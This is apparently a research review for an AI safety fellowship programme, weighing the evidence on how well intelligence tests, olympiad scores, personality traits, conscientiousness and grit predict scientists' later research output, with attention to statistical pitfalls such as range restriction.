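Few of the people in these surveys were scientists, and a representative sample of that size contains only about 65 people with an IQ above 145. SMPY covers that end of the scale, and it found no threshold either. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (2021), a review of creativity research, notes that several studies reporting a threshold had small samples and disagreed about where it was. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that people whose reasoning was below average as children rarely go on to major creative achievements, while high ability doesn't guarantee them.

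Even if achievement keeps rising with ability and there is no threshold, the increase can be small. In the surveys, ability explained from 0.2% to 25.6% of the variance, depending on the outcome. For creative achievement in science, the review cites a pooled correlation of 0.19, which corresponds to under 4% of the variance. Most of the underlying studies used questionnaires on which people listed their own achievements, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher.

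### The dispute over the GRE

GRE scores predict graduate students' grades and faculty ratings better than they predict publications or citations. In 2001 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues pooled studies of more than 80,000 graduate students and corrected the results for range restriction. The verbal and quantitative scores correlated at more than 0.3 with grades and more than 0.4 with faculty ratings, but at only about 0.1 with the number of papers a student published and about 0.2 with citations.

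The GRE's subject tests, which examine knowledge of a single discipline, were better predictors, with a correlation of about 0.2 with number of papers. An older study of psychologists, *Admissions Test Scores as Predictors of Career Achievement in Psychology*, had GRE scores for only 150 people, but found a correlation of 0.41 between the subject test and later citations. It suggested that subject tests may be more closely related to career performance than aptitude tests are. Subject test scores reflect interest and years of study as well as ability, which may be why they predict better.

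Two 2017 studies of biomedical students found no link between GRE scores and research output. Among 683 students at Vanderbilt, GRE scores didn't predict who finished the doctorate or how many first-author papers a student wrote. Among 280 at the University of North Carolina, the students who published most and those who published least had similar scores. Both universities had used the GRE to choose these students, so the range of scores was restricted, which tends to weaken correlations. But if the true correlation with papers is about 0.1, as Kuncel's figures suggest, these results are what one would expect.

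The argument became more heated in 2019, when Casey Miller and colleagues analysed who completed the degree among about one in eight of the students who had entered American physics doctorates between 2000 and 2010. Undergraduate grades significantly predicted completion in all four of their statistical models, the quantitative GRE did in two, and the verbal and physics GREs did in none. American physics graduates at the 90th percentile of the quantitative test were less than ten percentage points more likely to finish than those at the 10th. Miller and colleagues concluded that the tests predict completion less well than admissions committees assume, and that relying on them keeps out women and some ethnic minorities.

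Michael Weissman, a physicist, replied that the analysis contained elementary statistical errors. The different parts of the GRE correlate with each other, so a model that includes them all estimates the effect of each one imprecisely, and each can look insignificant even if together they predict well. Miller and colleagues had also adjusted for the rank of the university. A student with low scores at a highly ranked university probably had something else that impressed the admissions committee, so comparing students at universities of similar rank makes the scores look less useful than they are. Also, a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the effect is zero. Miller and colleagues stood by their conclusion in a published response.

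Weissman's objections are sound, and the physics data don't show that the GRE is useless. But this is of little help to a research programme, because the data are about who finishes a doctorate, which is a poor measure of research output. Even the most favourable large analysis, which corrects for range restriction, finds a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the GRE general test and research output.

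### Olympiad scores and where people start

A contest in the subject itself might measure talent better than a general test. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule traced about 4,700 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for each country's best secondary-school students. Each extra point, out of a maximum of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers later in life and 4.5% more citations. At that rate, a contestant who scored ten points more than another would write about 29% more papers and collect about 55% more citations, even though both were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries.

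Contestants from low-income countries wrote about a third fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score, had roughly half as many citations, and were less likely to do a doctorate in mathematics. A lack of talent is unlikely to explain the gap, since their scores were the same. If anything, a student who reached the same score with less coaching is probably more talented.

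The finding matters for admissions because a publication record reflects opportunity as well as talent. An applicant from a poorer country with a brilliant contest result and no papers may have lacked a supervisor, funding or a nearby research university. A forecast based on past contestants would be lower for this applicant than for someone from a rich country with the same score. But a fellowship supplies some of what was missing, so the forecast could be too low for anyone admitted.

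### Early stars and late developers

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the best adult performers were not outstanding when young. The review, published in *Science*, combined 19 datasets on 34,839 top performers in science, music, sport, chess and other professions. Of the chess players who ranked in the world's top ten as under-14s or as adults, nearly 90% were on only one of the two lists. The figures for international athletes and for top students at school and university were similar.

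These percentages make early success look less informative than it is. The review also reports that the top 1% of children in cognitive ability and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. Even if all those children had become top earners, they would have filled only a fifth of the places, and 80% of the people in the two groups combined would still have been in only one. In sport, junior internationals had 49 times the odds of other young athletes of becoming senior internationals. Most senior internationals still came from the other athletes, because there were so many more of them. The odds matter for a programme with few places, and by that standard the juniors would be an excellent choice.

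For scientists, the review goes further and claims that the very best started more slowly than the merely excellent. It compares 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, and finds that the laureates ranked lower for citations in their early years. It also compares 45 German laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students and took longer to get their first full professorship, a difference of about 0.4 SD. They also had more experience of other disciplines and of work outside science, by nearly 0.6 SD.

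Güllich and colleagues suggest that people who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them, learn more ways of learning, and are less likely to burn out. They conclude that elite programmes shouldn't select the top early performers. In their view, early results that are above average but not the very best, together with serious practice in about two other disciplines, are better signs of long-term potential.

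Everyone in these comparisons is a top performer, and choosing people that way can create a pattern in which the best adults did worse than their rivals when young. Güllich and colleagues answer part of this objection by arguing that range restriction and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme the next time) can't explain the pattern. They are right that range restriction alone weakens a correlation but doesn't reverse it.

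But selecting on two things at once can reverse a correlation, as with the fellows chosen on the sum of two traits. Suppose early and later achievement correlate at 0.5 among all scientists, and the comparison includes only those whose sum of the two is in the top 1%. Among those scientists, the correlation will be about -0.55. National prizes and Nobel nominations could work a little like this. A scientist who rises fast may win a national prize largely for early work, whereas one who starts slowly may need a Nobel-worthy discovery to be noticed. The laureates would then look like slow starters even if a fast start helped everyone. The same problem affects the finding about breadth, and the reply about range restriction doesn't address it.

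Even if the pattern is real, a programme can't apply it directly, because it holds among people who eventually reached the top, and nobody knows at admission which applicants will. Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that among ordinary applicants, those who perform better early still tend to perform better later. Their review is a reason not to reject someone for having spent three years in biology or philosophy before turning to AI safety, but it isn't a reason to prefer a weak record.

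### What a programme can use

Some people in effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, argue that their community overrates raw intelligence. They point out that clever people are just as prone as others to defend their own side's views, and are better at finding arguments for them. They also worry that people who compete to seem clever will add mathematics that a problem doesn't need. Critics reply that "overrated" means little without a number, and one guessed that the correlation between intelligence and impact among the movement's most committed members is about 0.55.

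That guess looks too high when compared with the evidence on research output. The general GRE's correlations with papers and citations were about 0.1 to 0.2, and the pooled correlation for creative achievement in science was 0.19. A correlation of 0.5 should also have shown up clearly among the Cambridge scientists, but it didn't. "Impact" is broader than publications, and better tests would probably raise these figures. But a selection committee that acts as if the correlation were 0.55 is probably giving intelligence at least twice the weight it deserves. 80,000 Hours' *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success* (2013) called general mental ability the best predictor of career success, but that advice was about jobs in general, where the evidence comes from hiring.

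A weak predictor can be worth using when a programme has ten applicants for every place. If a reasoning test correlates at 0.2 with later output, the top tenth of scorers would produce about a third of a standard deviation more than the average applicant. In practice the gain from adding the test would be smaller, because references, grades and coding tasks already measure much of the same ability. The test would help most with applicants who have had no chance to build a record. It would have to be hard enough that almost nobody gets full marks. Problems close to the work, such as finding the flaw in an experiment, would probably predict output better than abstract puzzles.

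The programme shouldn't set a score above which everyone counts as clever enough, since the evidence for such a threshold is poor. But it also shouldn't let a small gap in scores outweigh a completed research project. It should judge early achievements in light of the help and resources each applicant had. Two papers from a student who had to find a problem and a supervisor without help are a better sign than two from a student whose laboratory lists all its members as authors on every paper.

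## How much weight to give conscientiousness and other personality traits

Scientists tend to be more conscientious than other people, but the most successful scientists don't seem to be more conscientious than their colleagues. They stand out more for openness to new ideas, ambition and self-confidence. There is only weak evidence that the most careful and orderly applicants will become the best researchers.

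### The Big Five and how psychologists measure them

Most psychologists describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five. They found these by asking people to rate themselves on thousands of descriptions and looking for descriptions that went together. Conscientious people are orderly, dutiful and hard-working. People high in openness are curious about ideas and new experiences. Extraverts are sociable, energetic and assertive, agreeable people are kind and cooperative, and people high in neuroticism worry and get upset easily. (Grit, which means perseverance and steady interests over many years, overlaps heavily with conscientiousness.)

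Psychologists usually measure personality traits with a questionnaire. *How is personality related to research performance?* (Feng, Xie and Wu, 2024) used one with 20 statements, four for each trait, and asked people to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Agreeing with "Get chores done right away" raises the score for conscientiousness, and agreeing with "Do not have a good imagination" lowers the score for openness. When people retake a longer questionnaire of this kind three months later, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8 to 0.9. Random error in the questionnaires can therefore explain only a small part of why a trait correlates weakly with research output.

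### Scientists compared with other people

In 1998 Gregory Feist pooled the studies of personality and science published since 1950. He returned to them in a 2006 review (translated into Turkish by Kutal and Şahin, 2016, as *Gelişme ve Kişilik Bilimsel Düşünce, İlgi ve Başarıyı Nasıl Etkiler?*). The older studies used many different questionnaires, so Feist had to use some judgement in assigning each scale to one of the Big Five traits.

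In the 26 studies that compared scientists with non-scientists, the scientists scored about half a standard deviation (SD) higher on conscientiousness, so the average scientist is more conscientious than about 69% of non-scientists. They were also somewhat more introverted (0.26 SD) and more conventional (0.30 SD). Feist counted conventionality as low openness.

Later results don't all agree. Feist, in *Predicting interest in and attitudes toward science from personality*, found that among 655 undergraduates, those who were more conscientious, more introverted and more open were more interested in science, though the effects were small. Paul McCarthy and colleagues used software to infer the personalities of nearly 130,000 Twitter users from 200 tweets each. The scientists scored high in openness but low in conscientiousness and agreeableness. Tweets are a poor guide to how carefully someone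 works, so the questionnaires probably deserve more trust on conscientiousness. It is unclear whether scientists are more or less open than other people.

### Eminent scientists compared with their colleagues

Feist's analysis gives quite different results when it compares more creative scientists with less creative ones. The more creative scientists scored lower on conscientiousness and agreeableness. Matuschak's *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits* lists the traits on which they scored higher, including tolerance (0.77 SD), self-acceptance (0.69), flexibility (0.55), dominance (0.53) and openness (0.31).

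If half the scientists in a comparison count as more creative, a gap of 0.31 SD is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15, and a gap of 0.53 SD to about 0.26. The correlations across all scientists may be lower, because a study that compares eminent scientists with ordinary ones leaves out everyone in between.

Matuschak also reports a gap of 0.39 SD in extraversion, although Feist's 2006 review describes elite scientists as more withdrawn than their peers. Both can be true, because extraversion includes both assertiveness and sociability. Feist's creative scientists were confident and liked to be in charge, but they didn't particularly seek company.

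Several studies in the 2006 review concern motivation. Busse and Mansfield questioned 568 biologists, chemists and physicists, and found that commitment to work, described as a need to concentrate intensively for long periods, predicted the number of publications better than any other trait they measured. This fits the longer working hours of the scientific leaders whom McCabe and colleagues followed. Helmreich and colleagues found that, among 196 academic psychologists, those who enjoyed hard work and difficult tasks had more publications and citations, while those who liked beating other people had more publications but fewer citations.

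The evidence on unpleasant traits is harder to interpret. In a 1954 study of 514 technical and scientific staff, those who called themselves argumentative, assertive and self-confident had produced more, even after allowing for age. Feist found in 1993 that people tended to rate eminent scientists as more hostile. Both studies measured personality after the achievement, and success may make people more arrogant. The review also cites a study of 146 women scientists as evidence about eminence, but that study compared them with women in general, so it shows only how scientists differ from other people.

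Feist and Barron avoided the problem of timing by using assessments of students at age 27 and measuring their creative achievement at 72. Tolerance and psychological mindedness (an interest in how other people think and feel) explained up to an additional 20% of the variance in lifetime creativity after accounting for observers' ratings of intellect and potential. That is a large effect for personality, and few people would associate either trait with an arrogant genius. But when researchers pick the best of many scales after seeing the results, the effect usually shrinks in a new sample.

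### How a trait can help people enter science without marking out the best

Becoming a scientist requires completing years of coursework, meeting deadlines and writing a thesis. Very disorganised people often drop out or never apply. Those who remain are more alike in conscientiousness, and this range restriction weakens its correlation with their output.

Selection on two things at once can even make a helpful trait look harmful, as may have happened with the Nobel laureates. Suppose that conscientiousness correlates at 0.2 with later output and ability at 0.4, that the two traits are unrelated, and that only the top tenth of people on the sum of both become scientists. Among the scientists, conscientiousness will then correlate with output at about -0.07, even though being more conscientious would still help each of them. Feist's findings that creative scientists are less conscientious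 and less agreeable could both have arisen this way.

Fellowship applicants have been selected for conscientiousness more than the general public but less than established scientists, since many haven't done a PhD. Conscientiousness may therefore predict productivity better among them than among professors. Feng and colleagues cite one result that points this way. Lindahl found that more conscientious doctoral students were more productive during their doctorates.

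Conscientiousness may also matter more for some people than for others. Laura King and colleagues found that more conscientious people had more creative accomplishments if their creative ability was low, but fewer if it was high. The article *Is conscientiousness compatible with creativity* describes this as two routes to creative work, one through talent and openness and the other through persistence. Feng and colleagues also cite a study of political scientists in which conscientiousness mattered most for those low in openness, and vice versa. If that holds in AI safety, a careful and systematic applicant with few original ideas could still do well on a team with a long list of experiments to run.

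### Two newer studies of working academics

In a study published in 2014, Grosul and Feist emailed 3,183 academics at American research universities, and 10% replied. They analysed 145 natural and social scientists, leaving out computer scientists because the database they used covered that field poorly. They combined each scientist's number of papers, number of citations, h-index and one other citation measure into a single score.

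Feng and colleagues studied 189 academics who were applying for promotion at a Chinese university. They gave each publication up to four points, depending on the journal's rank, and added up the points. They merged extraversion and agreeableness into one trait.

| Trait | Correlation with output, Grosul and Feist | Correlation with output, Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.21 | 0.01 |
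| Conscientiousness | -0.03 | 0.08 |
| Neuroticism | 0.11 | -0.01 |
| Extraversion | 0.01 | -0.11 (with agreeableness) |
| Agreeableness | -0.08 | -0.11 (with extraversion) |

With samples of this size, each correlation could be off by about 0.15 in either direction. Conscientiousness could therefore have a small benefit, but a correlation of 0.3 among working academics would be very hard to reconcile with either study. In the American sample, career length correlated with output at 0.56, far more strongly than any trait did. After controlling for career length, gender and department, personality explained a further 8% of the variance in output, or about 5% after adjusting for the number of traits tested.

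In the American study, openness correlated at 0.21 with citations, which was statistically significant, and at 0.16 with number of papers, which wasn't. *Scientific Creativity*, a review article, concludes from the study that openness is related to the impact of a scientist's work but not to the number of papers. The sample is too small to support that distinction when the two correlations are so similar.

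Feng and colleagues conclude that conscientious and open academics perform better, even though the correlations are close to zero. Their statistical model estimates the effect of each trait among people who are alike on the others. The conscientious academics also tended to be sociable and agreeable, and in the model the benefit of conscientiousness and the disadvantage of sociability roughly cancel out, which may explain the weak correlation. But the benefit of conscientiousness depends on a direct link between personality and output, and adding such links didn't significantly improve the model's fit. Even if the benefit is real, a programme that ranked applicants by conscientiousness alone wouldn't be adjusting for their other traits, so the relevant correlation would be the unadjusted 0.08.

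The model also includes research engagement, measured by whether people feel energetic, proud and immersed in their research. More open academics were more engaged (0.28), and more engaged academics had higher output (0.18). Any effect of openness on output through engagement is therefore small (about 0.05, the product of the two). Engagement might still be useful to a programme, because a good project or mentor could raise it without changing someone's personality. But people may also feel energetic because their research is already going well.

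### Curiosity about ideas or about art

The personality trait openness includes "intellect", an interest in reasoning and abstract ideas, and a narrower "openness to experience", an interest in art, imagination and feelings. *Openness to Experience and Intellect Differentially Predict Creative Achievement in the Arts and Sciences*, by Kaufman and colleagues, found in four samples totaling 1,035 people that intellect predicted creative achievement in the sciences, while openness in the narrower sense predicted it in the arts.

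When Kaufman and colleagues also tested general cognitive ability and divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas), these seemed to explain at least part of the link between intellect and scientific achievement. People who reason well probably enjoy reasoning more. A programme that already sets applicants a hard reasoning problem would therefore gain less from asking whether they like solving such problems.

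An interest in art can occasionally help a scientist too. *Scientific Creativity* gives the example of Galileo, who had studied how painters use light and shadow, and recognised the dark and light patches on the moon as mountains that other astronomers had missed. But one case isn't enough to justify giving applicants extra points for painting.

### Conscientiousness in other jobs

Outside science, conscientiousness is regarded as a much better predictor of success. Wilmot and Ones (2019) used more than a century of research to examine how conscientiousness related to 175 aspects of working life. The University of Minnesota's *Conscientiousness is top personality predictor of positive career and work-related outcomes* reports that conscientiousness predicted success at work better than any other personality trait.

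The effect seems to be weaker in highly complex jobs, as Wilmot explains in the University of Toronto's *Being conscientious is one of the strongest predictors of success*. This fits the weak correlations among academics, since research is relatively complex work. The effect is possibly weaker because researchers often have to abandon their plans, whereas simpler jobs mostly involve carrying out a plan reliably. Range restriction may also contribute, since people in complex jobs have usually been through more selection.

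Wilmot adds that conscientiousness is particularly good at predicting who won't behave destructively at work. This matters to a programme even if very orderly fellows produce no more than moderately orderly ones, because one fellow who breaks a confidentiality agreement or reports experiments that were never run can do more harm than an average fellow does good. It makes sense to screen applicants for serious unreliability, but not to rank the reliable ones by how orderly they are.

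Wilmot and Ones later combined the evidence on all five traits for nine groups of occupations, and the University of Arkansas' *Personality Traits Predict Performance Differently Across Different Jobs* describes the results. One group was professionals, but scientists didn't have their own group, so the figures for professionals are a rough guide at best to researchers.

### Old evidence and a changed profession

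Most of what psychologists know about creative scientists concerns people who worked in the twentieth century. Roberts, Feist and colleagues (2024), in *Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer*, found that openness, dominance, ambition, intelligence and low agreeableness distinguished those scientists. They call for new tests in groups other than older white men, and for studies that measure people's traits and surroundings together, so that the effect of a good laboratory isn't mistaken for the effect of a trait, or the reverse.

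The profession has also changed in ways that could alter which traits help. Roberts led a project on the same subject from 2022 to 2024. The NOMIS Foundation's *Identifying the 21st Century Pioneering Scientist* describes the project and explains that much of science now happens in large teams that depend on outside funding, so leading a project takes different skills than it did even 20 years ago. A domineering professor with a small laboratory might have lost few collaborators in 1960 but could lose many today. The description lists no results, so it is still a guess that different traits help now. Until someone tests this, the traits of twentieth-century scientists are a weak basis for choosing AI safety fellows.

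### The personalities of alignment researchers

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, gave a Big Five questionnaire to about 125 alignment researchers. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap for neuroticism. They were slightly less agreeable than average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A separate sample of about 250 people active in effective altruism was more conscientious and agreeable than the researchers.

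AE Studio's survey describes who works in the field, but it didn't measure research output, so it can't show which traits predict good research. The researchers volunteered in response to posts on two online forums, and people who answer such posts may be more outgoing or more anxious about AI than those who don't. A programme that looked for applicants with the same profile would only reproduce the current membership. It could also favour anxious applicants, although anxiety may have drawn the surveyed researchers to the subject without affecting the quality of their work.

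AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion and a dislike of risk may discourage researchers from taking on bold projects. This is possible, but only a study that followed their projects could show it. The people who led or helped lead alignment organisations, about 22 people or 18% of the sample, were more optimistic by temperament than the other researchers. Optimism might help someone start an organisation, or running one that has survived might make people optimistic.

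### Using personality in selection

The correlations from research questionnaires don't carry over directly to admissions. Feng and colleagues promised their respondents confidentiality, so nobody had much to gain by pretending. Applicants who want a place do have a reason to pretend, and they can easily see which answer to an item like "Get chores done right away" looks better.

Exaggerated answers to a personality questionnaire change the ranking of applicants only if some people exaggerate more than others, and the problem gets worse the fewer people a programme admits. Suppose that one applicant in five raises their score by one standard deviation, and that these applicants are otherwise no different from the rest. If a programme admitted the top half of scorers, just under a third of its places would go to people who had exaggerated. If it admitted only the top tenth, about 55% would.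 This would be especially bad for AI safety, which depends on researchers reporting unwelcome results honestly.

People who have worked with an applicant can judge personality from what the applicant did. Some of the older studies also relied on observers. Ravenna Helson compared creative women mathematicians with less creative ones who had the same IQ, and observers who didn't know which were which described the creative ones as more rebellious and less conventional. Referees do know what the applicant has achieved, and this can bias their other judgements. In a study of 40 leading architects, scores on a difficult intelligence test were almost unrelated to experts' ratings of their creativity (a correlation of -0.08), but the research staff who had assessed the architects were more likely to call the creative ones intelligent (0.39). Referees are less likely to make this mistake if the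 programme asks about particular events, such as the last time the applicant missed a deadline or found an error in their own results. Referees may exaggerate too, but they usually have less at stake than the applicant.

Committees should be wary of treating rudeness as a sign of talent. The eminent scientists in the old studies were often dominant and sometimes hostile, but the hostility may have come with fame, or selection could have produced the same pattern. In Grosul and Feist's sample, agreeableness had almost no correlation with output. Scientists who scored high on a scale of impulsive, hostile and antisocial tendencies had slightly lower output (a correlation of -0.17). The psychologists who most liked to outdo others also had fewer citations.

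Difficult people also make their colleagues less productive, which a study of individual output doesn't measure. A fellow who produces 10% more than average but reduces the output of each of four teammates by 3% leaves the team slightly worse off. The loss is greater if one of the teammates is an Amplifier, whose main contribution is to other people's work.

But a programme that admitted only pleasant people might reject those who will tell a mentor that an experiment is flawed. Someone can be independent without being hostile, and a referee who has seen the applicant disagree with a senior colleague can usually tell the difference. It helps to ask the referee what evidence the applicant brought, whether they changed their mind when they turned out to be wrong, and whether the colleague would work with them again.

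## How much weight to give grit and persistence

Most research projects run into trouble, so people who give up easily are unlikely to succeed. But the most persistent applicants won't necessarily do the best research. Scores on the standard grit questionnaire correlate at most modestly with research output. When a field changes quickly, researchers who stay close to their old topics may publish more papers but get fewer citations for each.

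### What the grit questionnaire measures

The psychologist Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced grit in *Grit* (2007) and defined it as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Their questionnaire measures it with 12 statements, and people rate how well each describes them from 1 to 5. Some statements concern perseverance of effort, such as "I finish whatever I begin". Others concern consistency of interest, such as "My interests change from year to year", and agreeing with these lowers the score. A person's grit score is the average of the ratings. A shorter version has four statements of each kind.

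"Passion" here means keeping the same interests for years, not loving the work. Someone who finds their job dull but never thinks of leaving could score quite high.

Duckworth and colleagues tested whether grit predicted success in six groups, none of which consisted of researchers. They looked at the education of two samples of adults, the grades of undergraduates at an elite university, whether two classes of cadets stayed at the US Military Academy at West Point, and how far children got in a national spelling contest. On average, grit explained 4% of the variance in these outcomes, equivalent to a correlation of 0.2. Grit wasn't associated with higher IQ, and it still predicted success after they controlled for IQ and conscientiousness.

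### Staying at West Point

The largest test of grit also took place at West Point. Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, followed 11,258 cadets who entered over a decade, using measurements taken before training. Cognitive ability was the best predictor of academic and military grades. But according to the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Almanac, grit and physical ability mattered more than cognitive ability for who graduated within four years and who left early.

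Gritty cadets have a smaller advantage than some reports suggest. About 95% of all cadets complete summer training, and 98% of the grittiest do, according to NPR's *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit* (2016). In 2009 Duckworth and Patrick Quinn wrote that cadets who scored one SD above average in grit were "99% more likely to complete summer training", but it was the odds of finishing that nearly doubled. Doubling the odds raises a 95% completion rate by only two to three percentage points. Duckworth accepted the correction and pointed out that the original tables were right.

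West Point chooses cadets partly for academic ability, so range restriction makes ability look less important in this comparison than it is. Cadets with higher cognitive ability tended to have less grit, although the two are almost unrelated in most other groups. Selecting on several qualities at once can produce this pattern, as with the fellows admitted on the sum of two traits.

*In a Representative Sample Grit Has a Negligible Effect* (Zisman and Ganzach, 2020) avoided this problem by using a national survey of young Americans. It found that grit had a negligible effect on education and success at work compared with intelligence. But *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* (Lechner, Danner and Rammstedt, 2019) found that, among 2,246 working adults in Germany, those with more grit had higher incomes and more prestigious jobs than others with the same cognitive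 ability. Its five-statement scale mostly measured perseverance, which may explain the more positive result.

Fellowship applicants are probably more like cadets than like the general public, since most have already done well academically. So a reasoning test probably has less of an advantage over a grit questionnaire for choosing fellows than the American survey suggests. But original research is also quite different from completing a fixed course, because researchers aren't told what to do next and have to decide whether their current task is still worth doing.

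### Whether grit is conscientiousness under another name

*Much ado about grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2016) pooled 88 samples totaling 66,807 people. Grit correlated only 0.18 with academic performance and 0.84 with conscientiousness. Credé called grit "old wine in new bottles", meaning a new name for a trait that psychologists had studied for decades.

When Credé and colleagues compared people who were equally conscientious, those who scored higher on the perseverance half of the grit questionnaire did better academically (a standardised effect of 0.25). Scores on the other half, consistency of interest, made almost no difference (-0.05), and neither did the overall grit score (-0.02). A programme that already measures conscientiousness would therefore gain little by adding the full questionnaire.

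Perseverance may be useful only because it is a narrower measure than conscientiousness. A general conscientiousness score also counts tidiness, which probably has little effect on grades. Schmidt, Lechner and Danner (2020), in *New wine in an old bottle?*, gave 1,244 people the grit questionnaire and a questionnaire that divides conscientiousness into organisation, responsibility and productiveness. Perseverance was almost indistinguishable from productiveness, which makes sense because one of the productiveness statements describes a person who "works until the task is finished". Consistency of interest, the other half of grit, seemed partly distinct from conscientiousness, but it predicted less than perseverance in Credé's analysis.

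Duckworth agrees with much of this. She told NPR that the effect of grit is small to medium, and that grit is "a member of the conscientiousness family" but can predict success independently. She was also thinking of rewriting the questions about passion in her questionnaire. Duckworth and colleagues later conceded that statistical analysis of its results can't determine whether perseverance and passion form one trait.

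Other psychologists think the questionnaire is at fault. In a reply to critics, Bailey, Galinsky and several colleagues argue that the short version measures only perseverance. When they measured passion with a separate scale, people who had both passion and perseverance performed better. If they are right, the weak results for grit are poor evidence about whether passion matters. Those results still count against using the existing questionnaire to choose fellows.

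### Grit and research output

There is very little evidence on grit and research. *Higher Grit Scores Are Associated With Greater Scholarly Productivity* (Gosnell, Pareek and colleagues, 2024) surveyed trainee orthopaedic surgeons in the United States and Canada, who are expected to do some research during their training. Of the 4,832 trainees invited, 399 (8.3%) responded. Grit correlated at 0.27 with the number of publications and 0.28 with the number of first-author papers or presentations. Gosnell and colleagues call the effect small but recommend assessing grit when choosing trainees.

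That recommendation goes further than the survey can support. The trainees reported their grit and their publications at the same time, so those who had published a lot may have concluded that they were persistent. People also differ in how favourably they describe themselves. If this tendency correlated at about 0.5 with both answers, it would produce a correlation of 0.25 between grit and publications even if grit had no effect. More than nine in ten trainees didn't reply, so the correlation among all trainees could be higher or lower.

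Grohman, Ivcevic and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Passion and Persistence in Creativity*, found no such link with creative achievement. Two groups of university students, 131 and 325 people, completed a grit questionnaire and a list of public accomplishments in ten creative fields. Neither half of the questionnaire predicted creative achievement in either group, while openness correlated with it at about 0.4 in both. Most of the students were too young to have achieved much, so the result doesn't show whether grit matters later in a career.

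In a third group, of 215 high-school students, Grohman and colleagues also asked teachers who was most persistent, who tended to give up, and who was most and least passionate about the subject. Classmates named the most creative students. The teachers' nominations for persistence correlated at 0.27 with the classmates' nominations for creativity, and those for passion correlated at 0.25. The students' own perseverance scores correlated with the creativity nominations at only 0.14, and their consistency scores did not predict them. The teachers' views explained an extra 6% of the variance after Grohman and colleagues controlled for the Big Five traits and grit.

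Teachers may be better judges of persistence, because they can compare many students facing the same difficulties. But the teachers and classmates had watched the same students in the same lessons, so a student's general reputation could have influenced both groups' judgments. Helson and colleagues avoided this problem in a study that Grohman and colleagues cite. That study found that women whom observers at college had described as not giving up in adversity had more creative careers 30 years later.

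### Carrying on after a rejection

Another way to study persistence is to follow scientists after a career setback, since some carry on and others don't. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who had just missed the funding threshold for a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with those who had just passed it. As in the Dutch grant competition, the two groups were very similar when they applied.

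The preprint of *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that narrowly missing an NIH grant added more than 10% to a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. Yet the scientists who stayed after a near miss published papers with substantially higher impact over the next ten years than the narrow winners did.

The rejection itself may have improved the work of the near misses who stayed, perhaps because they rethought their projects or worked harder. Weaker scientists leaving could also explain their lead, since losing the weakest tenth of a group raises the average of the rest by about 0.2 SD even if nobody improves. But when Wang and colleagues removed the weakest narrow winners from the comparison until both groups had lost the same share of people, the near misses were still ahead. This is a demanding test, because it treats the people who left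 because of the rejection as if they would all have been among the weakest.

This evidence doesn't show that rejection is good for young scientists in general. If one in ten stops doing research because of it, the others have to produce 11% more to keep the group's total the same. The Dutch study also found no sign that a narrow loss improved people's later work. Wang and colleagues didn't measure grit, and some of those who left may have been just as persistent as those who stayed but had a family to support or a good offer elsewhere.

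A previous rejection shouldn't count against someone who reapplies to a programme, especially if it was narrow. If they have done better research since then, that is evidence of the useful kind of persistence.

### Staying with the same topic

Researchers can also persist by working on the same thing for years, which is closer to what Duckworth means by consistency of interest. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) studied what happened to such researchers when machine learning changed. In late 2012 a neural network called AlexNet recognised images far better than earlier methods, and over the next decade deep learning (the use of large neural networks with many layers) displaced much of the older statistical work.

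Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 researchers who had published at the ICML or NeurIPS conferences between 2003 and 2012. For every year up to 2022, they used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how similar each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones. They measured a paper's impact by its citation rank among all papers from the same conference and year. They then compared each researcher with themselves in other years, and adjusted for the number and standing of their co-authors.

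After 2012, researchers published about 0.28 more papers at these conferences in years when they stayed ten points closer to their earlier work, but those papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower for citations. Before then, staying close to earlier work made no clear difference to citations. The citation disadvantage was near zero until 2015 and then grew over the rest of the decade.

Old topics went out of fashion, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the disadvantage. Persistent researchers also got fewer citations than others who worked on the same topic in the same year. Dropouts don't seem to explain the disadvantage either. The many researchers who stopped publishing at the two conferences after 2012 tended to be junior and less productive, but they had been no more or less persistent than those who stayed. When Bao and colleagues added the leavers back into the analysis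 at their earlier level of impact, the disadvantage grew slightly.

Persistence is more clearly linked to publishing more papers than to having less impact. Bao and colleagues also matched 926 pairs of researchers who were similar before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. The more persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year. Their papers ranked only about one percentile point lower for citations, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

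It is also unclear which group contributed more overall. When Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their citation rank, the most persistent researchers scored highest. But researchers who had moved furthest from their old work were the most likely to have a year in the top 5% or 10% for impact. This second result may be partly an artefact of averaging. A year's impact is the average over that year's papers, and an average of one or two papers is more likely to be extreme than an average of five. People who changed direction published less, so they would have more extreme years even if their papers were no better.

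Other studies have found that changing direction can hurt researchers. Bao and colleagues cite several in which researchers who moved between fields faced penalties, and one in which frequent changes of topic reduced productivity early in a career but increased it later. Most fellows are early in their careers. Deep learning also spread unusually fast, so not changing direction probably hurt researchers more than it would in most fields.

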